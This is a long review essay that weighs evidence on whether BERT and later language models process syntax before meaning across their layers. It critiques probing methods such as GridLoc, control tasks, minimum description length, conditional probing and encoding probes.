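As an alternative to the expected layer, the critics ranked the 24 layers by the size of their gains and used tau to compare that ranking with depth. They had to read the ranks off unlabelled charts because the original paper gave no figures. A high tau means that the gains shrink steadily towards the top. Tau was 0.659 for part of speech, 0.261 for relations, and in between for the other tasks. These values correlate with pipeline order at −0.793, slightly weaker than the −0.869 for unevenness. The critics conclude that the evidence for a pipeline is at best inconclusive.

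I find the point about dispersion convincing and the point about ordinal data less so. A hidden state at layer 6 has been through six layers, so an average of layer numbers has a clear meaning, even if it does not measure how much processing took place. The critics also treat ranks as ordinary numbers. Numbering the tasks from 1 to 8 in the order the original paper lists them reproduces their −0.793, and Pearson's correlation assumes that those eight steps are equally far apart. That numbering also puts proto-roles and relations at the end of the pipeline, although Tenney and colleagues included neither in the order they reported. With only eight tasks, the gap between −0.793 and −0.869 is too small to be strong evidence.

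### Parallel stripes

Niu and colleagues propose another hypothesis that they think fits the data equally well. Surface, syntactic and semantic information might all run through BERT's layers side by side, with semantic information spread more evenly than the other two. Layers 2, 6 and 11 would then each contain all three kinds, whereas under the pipeline explanation layer 6 would contain mainly syntactic information.

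The two pictures differ less than they seem to, since information can be present at every depth but stronger at some, and Tenney and colleagues had themselves found semantic information widely spread. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, a part-of-speech study of Dutch models, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) found that even the information for a single task is spread over different parts of the network. Graichen and colleagues say that probing studies favouring the middle layers usually describe syntax as stronger there, rather than as absent elsewhere.

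The stripes hypothesis fits surface information poorly, because sentence length becomes much harder to recover in the upper layers. The 2019 probes read only the marker before the first word, but the decline also appears when that marker is left out. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) averaged the vectors of all the other tokens and trained a probe to estimate the exact number of words. It was right 91% of the time at the first layer and 44% at the last. The stripes hypothesis therefore has to allow at least one stripe to fade with depth. For syntax and meaning, the critics proposed no measurement that would distinguish stripes from a loose pipeline.

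### How GridLoc works

The critics' own probe, GridLoc, has attention weights that show how much it uses each layer and each token. These weights are separate from the attention inside BERT.

For each of BERT's 12 layers, GridLoc takes the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence. A small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time while keeping a running memory, assigns each token a score. The probe converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to combine the tokens into a single vector for the layer:

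v<sub>ℓ</sub> = a<sub>1,ℓ</sub>h<sub>1,ℓ</sub> + a<sub>2,ℓ</sub>h<sub>2,ℓ</sub> + … + a<sub>T,ℓ</sub>h<sub>T,ℓ</sub>

Here h<sub>t,ℓ</sub> is the hidden state of token t at layer ℓ, a<sub>t,ℓ</sub> is its weight, and T is the number of tokens. The probe then scores the 12 layer vectors, converts those scores into weights b<sub>1</sub> to b<sub>12</sub> in the same way, and combines the layers:

v = b<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + … + b<sub>12</sub>v<sub>12</sub>

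A small classifier predicts the answer from v. For the sentence "The children laughed", a tense probe might put 90% of its token weight on "laughed" at every layer, and 40% of its layer weight on layer 7. The researcher interprets these weights as showing where BERT stores the information.

GridLoc computes new mixing weights for each sentence, whereas Tenney and colleagues learned one set per task and used it for every sentence. It also uses every token, while Jawahar and colleagues used only the opening marker. Niu and colleagues applied it to the 12-layer BERT and the same ten tasks. They trained each probe from 20 random starting points, called seeds, and recorded it after each of 30 epochs, or passes through the training data.

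### What GridLoc found about layers and tokens

The results for layers resembled the earlier ones. Tau, calculated from the top-weighted layer in every run and epoch (600 values per task), was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The surface tasks relied on low layers, while the syntactic and semantic tasks both relied on the middle and upper layers.

The choice of layer also varied a good deal. On the word-order task, the layer with the highest weight had a standard deviation across sentences of 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. Many sentences peaked at layer 12 with the first seed but not with the second. In one run on the odd-word task, the average layer weights did not settle until about epoch 15.

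The standard deviation of the chosen layer ranged from 0.58 layers for tree depth to 2.36 for tense. According to the paper's text, all but two tasks vary by a full layer or more, but its table lists four with standard deviations below one layer. Choosing among 12 layers at random would give a standard deviation of 3.45, so the choice of layer is noisy but, for most tasks, far from random.

Token positions were much steadier. For nine of the ten tasks, the probe put most of its weight on the same token at almost every layer:

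| Task | Where most of the token weight falls |
|---|---|
| Sentence length | the marker before the first word |
| Word content | the listed word itself ("clay", in one example) |
| Top constituents | the first one or two words |
| Word-order swap | the two swapped words |
| Tense | the verb, or its ending |
| Subject number | the subject noun, or its ending |
| Object number | the object noun, or its ending |
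| Odd word | the noun or verb that replaced the original |
| Swapped clauses | the conjunction between the clauses |

When a sentence had no swapped words, the weight went to prepositions, determiners and punctuation, where a swap would be easy to notice. Niu and colleagues consider this pattern stronger than anything they found about layers, and it is their main reason for suggesting that layer depth may not be the best way to explain BERT.

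### The tree-depth anomaly

The exception was tree depth, for which the probe used different kinds of words at different layers. The table shows the average layer at which tokens of the five most common parts of speech received the most weight.

| Part of speech | Number of tokens | Average top layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 19,077 | 7.33 |
| Punctuation | 23,402 | 7.18 |
| Pronouns | 16,120 | 6.68 |
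| Verbs | 18,277 | 5.03 |
| Prepositions | 11,129 | 3.19 |

The critics then measured how well a token's top layer predicts which of two word classes the token belongs to. The five strongest correlations, from 0.399 to 0.483, were all for pairs that included prepositions. So the probe separates prepositions from other words fairly well, but the evidence that it separates the other classes from one another is weaker.

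Niu and colleagues argue that the pattern must come from linguistic knowledge in BERT, not from the probe learning its task, because the training data contained no part-of-speech labels. They also argue that the pattern contradicts the pipeline, because different kinds of information from the same level, such as nouns and prepositions, occupy different layers.

Neither conclusion is secure. Most parts of speech can be identified from word form alone, as Tenney and colleagues found, so a probe can learn to focus on "of" and "to" without BERT doing any grammatical analysis. This focus is useful because a preposition usually opens another phrase and so tends to deepen the tree. The second conclusion rests on confusing the words a probe focuses on with the information it extracts from them. A probe that focuses on prepositions at layer 3 may be using something other than their part of speech,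 and information about which words are nouns may be just as available at layer 3 as at layer 7. The critics themselves say it is unclear how the pattern relates to tree depth.

### Seeds, runs and the number of tasks

The 20 seeds changed the probe's starting point, but every run used the same copy of BERT. The differences between seeds are therefore evidence about GridLoc. They do not show whether a BERT trained again from scratch would arrange its layers differently.

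*The MultiBERTs* (2021) presented 25 such copies and found that the choice of copy explained most of the variation in results on a test of gender bias. The copies look more alike on linguistic tasks. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) probed five of them on nine tasks and found only minor differences in the scores. The directions in which the probes found the information differed by more than 80 degrees out of a possible 90, but there is no reason to expect separately trained networks to use the same coordinates. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) likewise found stable probing results across ten training runs for each of five sizes of another language model. However, stable scores do not guarantee a stable order of layers. Running GridLoc on several of the 25 copies would test directly whether the order is stable.

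Niu and colleagues consider their tau of 0.134 more robust because it rests on 600 values per task. Repeated runs reduce the noise from the probe, but they do not add tasks, so the comparison between syntax and meaning still rests on three syntactic tasks and five semantic ones. The 600 values also include every epoch from the first, although the layer weights in the example run took about half of training to settle.

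### Attention weights as evidence

The case for GridLoc assumes that a high attention weight indicates that the information is present. Niu and colleagues acknowledge some controversy about this, but say that attention has generally proved a good indicator of importance, citing two papers.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items from the attention layer of text classifiers to see when the decision changed. Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But for 10 of their 16 main models, on more than half of the test texts, the decision changed after fewer removals when they ranked items by gradient (how sensitive the output is to each weight) than when they ranked them by attention. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to what matters and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

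In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that very different attention weights can produce the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that such alternative weights do badly on a simple diagnostic test, so the earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention for explanation. Their reply did not prove that attention is useful for this purpose, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

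A further problem affects GridLoc more than the method it was meant to improve on. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They allowed attention only on the first five words of each review or on four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", added to every review. In one version, the model put 68% of its attention on "A" for positive reviews, and about 93% on the other three letters for negative ones. The model had learned to encode the answer in where it placed its attention.

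GridLoc could do the same with layers, since it chooses new weights for every sentence. It might learn to put more weight on layer 12 when two words are swapped and on layer 9 when they are not, and the classifier could then infer the answer partly from the weights. This may explain the extra peak at layer 12 on the word-order task, though I don't know whether it happened. Fixed mixing weights can't carry such a signal because they are the same for every sentence.

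Niu and colleagues also argue that attention weights avoid overfitting because they are not the target of the training. But training adjusts these weights along with the classifier to improve the probe's predictions, so they can overfit too. Training the same probe on random labels is a useful check. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) did this for an attention probe that predicts a language model's final answer, and accuracy fell from 88% to 28%, no better than chance. The GridLoc paper reports neither this check nor the accuracy of its probes.

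### Doubtful labels

All the tau values depend on which tasks count as semantic. One of the paper's reviewers questioned the classification, and Niu and colleagues agreed in a footnote that tense, subject number and object number are arguably matters of syntax or word form. They did not repeat the test with different labels.

The concession supports the pipeline explanation that the re-analysis questioned. If those three tasks count as syntactic, the eight tasks give 10 concordant pairs and no discordant ones, and tau rises from 0.269 to 0.602. Only 3 of the 28 ways to pick two semantic tasks out of eight give a tau that high. This calculation is not in the paper, and it has two weaknesses: it leaves only the odd-word and swapped-clauses tasks to represent meaning, and it changes the labels after the results are known.

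There is also reason to doubt the subject number task, which Mohebbi and colleagues left out of their discussion because they found significant errors in its labels. It accounts for two of the three discordant pairs in the critics' test. Without it, and with the original labels otherwise unchanged, there are 8 concordant pairs and 1 discordant pair, and tau is 0.490. But 7 of the 35 possible labellings would give a tau at least that high, so the result is still compatible with chance.

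### Do token positions explain more than depth?

The token positions may be steady largely because the tasks determine them. A probe for the tense of the main verb will rely on the verb, and a probe for a particular word will rely on that word. Because BERT's layers add to each token's vector instead of replacing it, the vector is likely to keep much of the word's identity at every depth. A probe on an untrained BERT might well rely on many of the same positions, but the critics did not report that comparison.

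The residual stream also biases the comparison between tokens and layers. Neighbouring layers hold similar versions of the same vector, so using layer 9 instead of layer 8 makes little difference to a probe's performance, whereas neighbouring words can be entirely different. We should therefore expect token choices to be steadier than layer choices even if BERT did process language in a loose order.

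The positions are probably real, because Mohebbi and colleagues had found similar ones a year earlier with a gradient method. They avoided attention weights as potentially misleading, citing Serrano and Smith among their reasons. They found that tense depended most on verb endings, object number on articles and the ending "-s", and the word-order task on the swapped words. For sentence length, the full stop and the closing marker mattered most in the higher layers. GridLoc favours the opening marker there, but Mohebbi and colleagues had left it out of their sentence vectors.

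Their study also covers the ending "-s", which can mark a plural noun or a present-tense verb. BERT starts with the same vector for both uses, but they form separate clusters after the first few layers. A full explanation has to include both the token and the depth.

### What survives of the pipeline claim

The re-analysis casts considerable doubt on the slogan that syntax is in the middle layers and meaning is at the top, because the best layers for the two groups of tasks overlap enough to see without a statistical test. It casts much less doubt on the weaker claim that semantic information becomes available somewhat later on average.

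The test on eight tasks had very little chance of finding an order, so its failure to find one doesn't show that there isn't one. Given the best layers in the 2019 table, fewer than 5% of random labellings would have done as well only if the three syntactic tasks had taken the lowest places available, layers 6, 6 and 7. Niu and colleagues rightly call the result "inconclusive". Their tests also contain no data on how people process sentences, so the objection to pseudo-cognitive explanations needs other support.

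One of the critics has since reported evidence for the order. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) used a method that requires no probe to look for tokens whose direction predicts the length of other tokens' vectors. They call a token a repelling magnet if vectors that point the same way tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if those vectors tend to be long. In BERT's early layers, most of the repelling magnets were function words such as "the" and "was".

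They then trained BERT for particular tasks and set the vectors of strong magnets to zero. Removing the repelling magnets at layer 2 cut the accuracy of part-of-speech tagging to 11%, compared with 79% when they removed the same number of random tokens, while the accuracy of judging whether a text was positive or negative fell only to 81%, against 84% for random tokens. At layer 12, removing attracting magnets lowered the sentiment score to 70%, against 90% for random tokens, and barely affected tagging. (The paper gives 91.5% as the normal tagging accuracy and 94.9% as the normal sentiment accuracy, but tagging still scores 94.9% after some removals, so the two figures have probably been swapped.)

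Liu and colleagues present this as support for early syntax and late semantics. It is better evidence than a probe score because they changed the network and measured the effect. However, the removal experiments compare only one syntactic task with one semantic task. The separation is also less clear at layer 1, where removing the magnets cut sentiment accuracy to 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

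## What a trained probe can show about a layer

Niu and colleagues set aside the question of whether probing can work, which other researchers had debated since 2019, often using part-of-speech tagging in ELMo as the test case. That debate matters for explanations by layer depth because it concerns how to interpret a difference between two layers' probe scores.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret because the probe is itself a trained model. If a probe labels parts of speech with 97% accuracy, the layer may have separated nouns from verbs, or it may only preserve which word it was given, while the probe has learned from its training data that "of" is a preposition.

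### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 that the real task uses. If "run" happens to draw "adverb", every "run" counts as an adverb, whatever the sentence. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can do well on this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

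selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives the results, in per cent, for three probes that Hewitt and Liang trained on ELMo's first layer with about 40,000 sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

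The large probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 21 points on random ones. Because the large probe can learn almost any tagging scheme, its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the same kind of probe did better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Tenney and colleagues also used probes with a hidden layer, so the same concern applies to the pipeline results.

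Hewitt and Liang found that memorisation inflates some layers' scores more than others, which can change the order of the layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that the probe exploits word identity, which is easier to recover from the first layer because that layer is closer to the word vectors. They described the pattern as consistent across probes and tasks, but their table shows that on the dependency task the simpler probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2).

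A higher selectivity need not mean that a layer holds more grammar. Between ELMo's two layers, accuracy on real tags falls by 0.6 points and accuracy on random tags falls by 6.0. The second layer gains its whole advantage from the probe's failure on random tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.<br>

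The right control also depends on the shortcut a probe might use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the general method of using random labels, but *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) needed two versions of it. Its probes predicted whether copying a hidden state into another run of a model would succeed, and states from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by detecting a state's position. The first control gave all the states at a position the same random label, and the second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they had detected more than position.

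Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the idea behind selectivity. They argued that knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising, so it is odd to prefer probes that are bad at memorising. The control task is also unlike language, because it requires "love" to be always a noun or always a verb, when it can be either in English.

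*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its method, which prompts the language model for the labels, scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real tags. Judged by this gap, known as selectivity, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

### Counting the effort

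Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how difficult it is for a probe to reach its score. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. They each train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next batch, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. Encoding a label takes −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it. A label with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.01.

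Sending the tags takes few bits if a layer arranges the words so that a probe can learn the pattern from a few examples. It takes many more if the probe has to memorise thousands of words first, even if its accuracy ends up high. On ELMo's plain word vectors, a probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000.

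Encoding the real tags took 96,000 bits with the first layer and 115,000 with the second, which again locates part of speech in the first layer. Voita and Titov found the same order with all five random seeds they tried. Accuracy was less dependable. The first layer led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed and trailed by 97.38% to 97.48% with another.

The two papers disagree about the layers mainly because one subtracts the control task result and the other doesn't. Random tags took 515,000 bits to encode at the first layer and 717,000 at the second. Voita and Titov don't subtract the code length of the real tags from these figures, but doing so leaves 419,000 and 602,000, so the second layer would score higher on code length as well. Whether to subtract depends on whether a layer should be rated higher for making words harder to identify, which no measurement can settle.

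### Processing cannot add information

Pimentel and colleagues also made a more radical argument. They proposed that probing should estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing a representation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. In the English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.23 bits when the best probe was given the word's vector from multilingual BERT.

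A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, limits what a network can do to this quantity. Applying a function to some data can destroy information about T but cannot create any. Each layer is a function of the one below, so if S is the sentence and X<sub>ℓ</sub> is the full set of hidden states at layer ℓ, then

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; X<sub>1</sub>) ≥ I(T; X<sub>2</sub>) ≥ … ≥ I(T; X<sub>L</sub>)

Layer 6 therefore cannot contain more information about syntax than layer 5 or the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues then assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. In that case, one could in principle recover the sentence from the last layer, so every layer must contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) supports a similar assumption for decoder-only models, which predict the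 next word from the preceding ones. BERT is not a decoder-only model, but the assumption is plausible for it too.

A probe usually takes one token's vector as input rather than all the tokens' vectors. The information in that vector can increase as attention brings in the other words, but attention can reach every word in the sentence from the first layer on. Once a token's vector differs for every possible sentence, it has no more information to gain. Jawahar and colleagues' agreement probe improved between layers 1 and 8, probably because information that had been present much earlier became easier to extract.

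On this view, a researcher should use the strongest probe available, because a weaker one underestimates the information in the representation. There is also no real difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure and one that learns the task. A perfect probe would measure only how much a sentence determines its own labels, which is a property of language rather than of BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, in eleven languages. Their results show how far real probes are from perfect. BERT's vectors should never be less informative than fastText's, yet their estimated gain in information about part of speech was positive in only five languages and fell to −0.13 bits in Turkish. The researchers attribute the negative values to the difficulty of learning from limited data. On grammatical relations, which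 depend more on context, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but the gain was never more than about 12% of the initial uncertainty.

On this argument, "more syntax at layer 6" can only mean that syntax is easier to extract there. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this interpretation but said researchers still needed a rigorous definition of ease.

### Usable information

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) replied in *Conditional probing* that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure. An encrypted document and its decrypted version contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted version. A network's layers may likewise make information usable without adding any.

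They adopted a measure called V-information, which limits the reader to a chosen family of functions, V. It has the same form as mutual information, except that the uncertainty remaining is the lowest that any function in V can achieve:

I<sub>V</sub>(R → T) = H<sub>V</sub>(T) − H<sub>V</sub>(T | R)

V-information measures how much a representation helps predict a label when the predictor must come from a set of functions V. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, and processing can't increase it. If V contains only linear classifiers, processing can increase it a great deal. "Layer 6 has more syntax than layer 2" is then a defensible claim, meaning that a linear classifier can predict syntactic labels better from layer 6.

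A linear probe shows how easily a linear classifier can extract information from a layer. This may differ from how easily the network itself can extract it, because the network's later layers are not linear classifiers. A later layer might easily extract information that a linear probe cannot, or ignore information that the probe extracts easily.

### What a layer adds to the word itself

Hewitt and colleagues also changed how a probe's score is compared with a baseline. The usual method trains one probe on a layer and another on the baseline B, such as the initial word vectors, and subtracts:

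baselined score = score(layer) − score(B)

Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes:

conditional score = score(B and layer together) − score(B alone)

Suppose a probe that sees only the word tags 90 of 100 tokens correctly. A layer holds the right tag for the other 10 and nothing about the 90, so a probe that sees only the layer gets perhaps 30 right, including some lucky guesses. The usual comparison subtracts the word's score from the layer's and gives 30 − 90 = −60, a negative result for a layer that holds useful information. Conditional probing gives the probe both the word and the layer, so it tags all 100 correctly, and the layer's contribution is 100 − 90 = 10.

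They applied both methods to ELMo and to RoBERTa, a 12-layer model with the same basic design as BERT, using linear probes. In RoBERTa, the usual comparison shows part-of-speech information decaying in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already supplied by the word vectors decays, while the rest persists into much deeper layers. Conditioning reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations but didn't change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

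For ELMo, the five measures described so far give these results for part of speech:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe (%) | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1 |
| Selectivity (points) | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Code length (thousands of bits, lower is better) | 96 | 115 | 1 |
| Baselined score (bits) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Conditional score (bits) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1, narrowly |

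The rows are not strictly comparable, since the last two come from a different collection of texts with 17 tags instead of 45. But the network is the same in every row, and the choice of baseline is enough to change which layer does better or nearly erase the difference. In BERT, Jawahar and colleagues' untrained baseline likewise moved the best layer for subject number from 6 to 9.

This matters for the pipeline claim because part of speech is the lowest task in the order. Tenney and colleagues' cumulative scoring, which is close to conditional probing with all the lower layers as the baseline, shows where a property first becomes easier to extract. Conditioning only on the word vectors shows how long the property stays easy to extract after that. Part of speech can therefore become easy to extract early and stay that way almost to the top, so a researcher who assigns it to "the lower layers"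 reports only where that begins.

### Floors and ceilings

Comparisons between tasks have a further problem, since some labels are easier to guess than others. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between two reference points. The floor is the score that some simple inputs, named in advance, can achieve without the network. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The result is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

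share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers that estimated an effect by combining the results of several simulated studies. To weight the studies properly, a model had to infer how much the true effect varied between studies. A probe for the total weight explained 64% of the variance on familiar data and 40% on data with noisier studies. The noisier data were less informative, but the model's representation was as good as before. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the share of the range between them that the probe recovered went from 78% to 82%. The conditional score, by contrast, roughly halved.

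Garg also rescored some well-known probes. One study had trained a model on the moves of Othello games and used probes to recover the board. Its linear probe for black, white and empty squares was right 74% of the time, a score that requires no information about flips, since a baseline using only who placed each disc reaches 80%. When a later study relabelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe reached 99% against a baseline of 81%, which is hard to explain without information about flips. Probes that detect a chat user's age, gender, education or income scored 94 to 98%, but word and letter patterns in the conversation alone gave 92 to 98%.

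Floors and ceilings put a layer's peak score in proportion to the improvement that was possible. They cannot change which layer is best for a single task, because they depend on the data and are the same for every layer. On the tense task, Jawahar and colleagues' best layer beat Conneau and colleagues' average of word vectors by only about one point. If that average is the floor and the ceiling is 100%, the layer closes about 8% of the gap between them. This figure is rough because the two studies trained their probes separately and Garg recommends choosing the floor before seeing the scores.

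Garg's own scores have a similar weakness. For the published language-model probes other than Othello, the ceiling is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1. A poor estimate of the floor would also make a network look better than it is.

### Predicting the hidden state instead

A high score doesn't show how much of a layer is devoted to a property. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction by predicting the hidden state from a set of known features, such as a word's part of speech and its position in the parse tree. They then remove one group of features and retrain the probe. The rise in unexplained variance measures what that group contributes beyond all the others.

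The two directions can give very different results. Shen and colleagues trained a speech model to identify speakers and examined its top layers. An ordinary probe could still identify the speech sounds in the input with above-baseline accuracy. But removing the phonetic features from the encoding probe barely affected its results, while removing the speaker's identity left almost all of the variance unexplained.

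For BERT, Shen and colleagues compared syntactic features with fastText word vectors on about 180,000 tokens. Removing either did some damage, but removing the word vectors did more. They concluded that BERT's syntactic information is not just a by-product of its information about words.

The comparison partly reflects how many numbers each group contains. The word vectors have 100 dimensions, and cutting them to 25 in a speech model reduced their contribution to about 57% of its original size. Some of the contribution credited to syntax may also come from the word's position and the number of words in the sentence, which the "syntactic" group includes. BERT receives each token's position as part of its input, and Jawahar and colleagues classed sentence length as surface information.

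### Probed syntax and grammatical performance

If a probe's score reflected syntax that a model uses, we might expect models with higher scores to make better grammatical choices. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Their main probe looks for a parse tree in the geometry of the hidden states. It learns a linear map B under which the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the tree:

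‖B(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

The probe's score is the share of the tree's links that it recovers. Agarwal and colleagues trained a probe at every layer, kept the best layer for each model, and also tried two other designs. They measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, which has 67 test suites of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

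Across the 32 models, the main probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). One of the other probe designs showed no relationship. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, only agreement between a pronoun like "herself" and its antecedent had a significant relationship with any syntax probe. Even that result may be due to chance, because a control probe designed to have no access to syntax significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms. The control probe had learned only how similar words are in a fixed set of word vectors.

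Agarwal and colleagues tested too few models (32) to support their claim that probing does not predict performance "at all". Their best estimate is that models scoring 10 points higher on the probe score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The published p-value implies that the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a gain of about 3 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

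The tests on individual sentences are harder to dismiss. On four difficult suites, they checked whether the probe had found the most important link, such as the one between a verb and its subject, and whether the model had chosen the right sentence. In three of the four, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models. Unrelated outcomes would match about as often. If the probe and the model were each right on 60% of sentences, independently of each other, they would match on 52%.

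A model might still use a tree that these probes recover badly, or use the tree on some sentences and a shortcut on others. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden state, for example by erasing the syntactic information, and check whether the model's prediction changes.

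## Layer-by-layer probing of later models

Nearly all the evidence for the pipeline claim comes from BERT. The claim describes something general about how transformers learn language if larger models with different training show the same order of layers, but otherwise it may describe only BERT.

The broadest evidence on this comes from Graichen and colleagues, who reviewed 337 papers released up to the end of July 2025. Of these, 56 reported where in a network probes recovered syntax best, most often in the middle layers, though the reviewers warn that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" in different places. Because these studies typically treat the difference between layers as one of degree, Graichen and colleagues prefer a picture of gradual, overlapping change to a strict pipeline of separate modules. That picture also fits the loosely bounded stages that other researchers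 have found by altering layers.

Much later work therefore supports the claim that BERT handles syntax in its middle layers. But the review covers only syntax, so it cannot show whether meaning is handled in later layers. The 56 studies are also unlikely to all be independent confirmations. BERT and its variants supply 58% of all the results in the review's database, and 69% of the papers test only English. Only 13% of the studies cover both models that use context on both sides, like BERT, and models that read from left to right, like GPT-2.

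Graichen and colleagues checked 147 probing studies and found that probes recovered syntactic information in 85% of them. This rate was about the same for every kind of syntax, whereas the models' grammatical accuracy varied a lot from one kind to another. This difference, like the weak relationship that Agarwal and colleagues found across 32 models, is a reason not to treat a probe's success as a measure of grammatical ability.

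In an early test outside English, de Vries and colleagues probed a Dutch BERT and a multilingual BERT on four tasks and found roughly the familiar order of tasks across layers in both. But the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model. So even within the BERT family, models can share the rough order but differ in which layers are most informative for a given task.

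### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from the original BERT to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They covered six languages but tested most of the models only in English. Their probes predicted a word's lemma, or dictionary form, and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The lemma of "walked", for example, is "walk".

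The paper exists in several versions with different findings. An earlier version, *Echoes of BERT*, reported that the hierarchical organisation persists across eight tasks in modern models, with parts of speech and grammatical links earliest, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations later. The latest version, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, appeared at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. In it, Li and Subramani concentrate on word identity and inflection, and the main text contains no eight-task result. They do not refute the earlier finding, but they no longer argue for it, so *Echoes of BERT* is the version to cite as evidence of a pipeline in modern models.

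In the first layers, a linear probe identified a word's lemma 80 to 100% of the time. Its accuracy then declined with depth, by amounts that varied widely across models and languages. It fell from 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a later relative of BERT, but stayed fairly high in the deeper layers of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. In Turkish it fell from 95% to 25%, but in Russian only to between 60% and 80%.

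A small non-linear probe did better than the linear one in the later layers, so at least part of the linear probe's decline comes from a change in how the network stores the word, not a loss of information. This is expected, because the initial word vector stays in the residual stream and a linear probe has to separate it from everything later layers have added.

For inflection, by contrast, linear probes scored 90 to 100% at every layer in English, and non-linear probes did no better. Scores were somewhat lower in Turkish, which builds long words out of many suffixes, but they still varied little across layers, from 85 to 92%.

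The lemma results resemble the surface stage of the pipeline, since Jawahar and colleagues also found that word content and sentence length become harder to recover towards the top of BERT. The inflection results don't match any stage, because inflection is equally easy to recover at every depth.

They also look quite unlike the results for tense in BERT, which peaked at layer 9, probably because the studies probed different tokens. Jawahar and colleagues probed only the opening marker, whereas Li and Subramani probed the inflected word, where an ending like "-ed" often reveals the inflection before the first layer. A researcher who used both methods on the same network could find a tense "stage" with only one of them.

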